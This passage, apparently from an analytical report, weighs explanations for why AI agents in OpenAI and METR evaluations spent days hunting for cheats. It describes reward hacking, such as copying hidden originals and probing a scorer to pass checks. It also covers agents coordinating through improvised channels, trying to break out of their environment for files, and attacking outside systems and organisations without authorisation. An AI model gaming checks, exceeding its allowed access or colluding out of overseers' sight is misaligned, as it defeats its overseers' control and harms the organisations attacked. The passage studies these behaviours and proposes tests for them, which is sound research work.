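Agents may also have worked for days because training had given them little reason to limit their effort. Some had budgets large enough to run that long, and OpenAI found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the exchange of messages. One agent justified helping another by noting that it had a large budget and room for exploratory research. The hacking models in the TRACE experiments also had no incentive to shorten their reasoning.

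The link with reasoning effort is weak evidence, however, because an agent that works longer also has more time to come across the messages. METR did not investigate training, and OpenAI's discussion of the models' persistence does not mention whether training penalised them for using computation.

The agents valued their remaining budgets. One was reluctant to end its run for an experiment because that would waste the budget it had left, and agents organising risky experiments looked for volunteers with little budget left. This is how one would expect an agent to treat a limit on its budget rather than a penalty for using it. Unused budget is valuable only while it can still improve the chance of a pass, which ends when the agent submits. The student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model uses all ten of his hours for the same reason.

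Training records could count against this explanation if they showed that each extra hour of computation noticeably reduced the reward. An experiment that penalised agents for every step could also count against it, if the agents learned to account for the penalty elsewhere but still spent days on a cheat that was unlikely to work.

### A cheat that many agents could share

A method that takes too long to develop for one task may save time when it can be used for hundreds. As an invented example, suppose that honest work takes 40 hours per task, while a general cheat takes 6,000 hours to develop and one hour per task to use. The cheat averages 61 hours per task over 100 tasks and 31 hours over 200. It starts to save time overall at 154 tasks.

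The ExploitGym agents were looking for such a cheat. They divided up the work, shared files and assigned each other tasks, and METR judges that together they achieved some things a single long-running agent probably could not have. But ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, according to OpenAI, their efforts did not improve the evaluation score.

Sharing the risks makes sense for the group, but each agent was scored on its own task. An agent that cared only about its score would let others take the risks and then use what they found. METR did not notice agents doing this, and some risked or gave up their own chance of a pass to test an idea for the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then decided that its chance of passing was probably already close to zero and that sacrificing its run was rational.

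This explanation therefore depends on the agents having some reason to help each other. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and later found that in rare cases they had also learned in training to cooperate through improvised channels. Only 21 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, but each agent would also have benefited from a shared cheat.

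Sharing cannot be the whole explanation if agents with nobody to share with take equally laborious routes, and there is already some evidence that they do. The BrowseComp attempts came from independent runs. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It worked on the problem at length and, before the exchange of messages began, tried to break out of its environment to get the files.

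### What earlier training had rewarded

Finally, the agents may have searched for exploits because training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating and the probing of surrounding systems both became more common in training runs that contributed to the main model. Rogero points out that OpenAI continued training after it discovered in early July that agents had been exploiting its internal service.

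An Anthropic experiment, which Financiarul also describes, suggests that such rewards can have this effect. After training had repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, it attacked systems outside its assignment in a cybersecurity exercise to get the correct answers.

METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. That looks more like a learned habit of exploring than a careful weighing of risks and benefits. But at least one agent did weigh them. Shortly before submitting its work, it considered an experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task. The agents' efforts to satisfy a check that did not exist also fit the evidence that training can make models act on their beliefs about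 a grader.

OpenAI's figures show that cheating and probing increased during training, but not how the same model would have behaved without those rewards. Models may also find more exploits simply because they are more capable. The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one in environments with exploitable faults and one in environments without them, and give both the same impossible tasks. If both attacked outside systems equally often, training in exploitable environments would not explain the attacks.

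Evidence from other incidents may also help. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti OpenAI, oltre 100 organizzazioni colpite* reports that OpenAI is examining about 50 petabytes of data from the period before the attack, and that unauthorised activity by its agents has affected more than 100 organisations. California has sued the company. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but made only 27 public. If many of these incidents began with tasks that the agents could have solved honestly, a habit learned in training would explain the incidents better than impossible tasks would.
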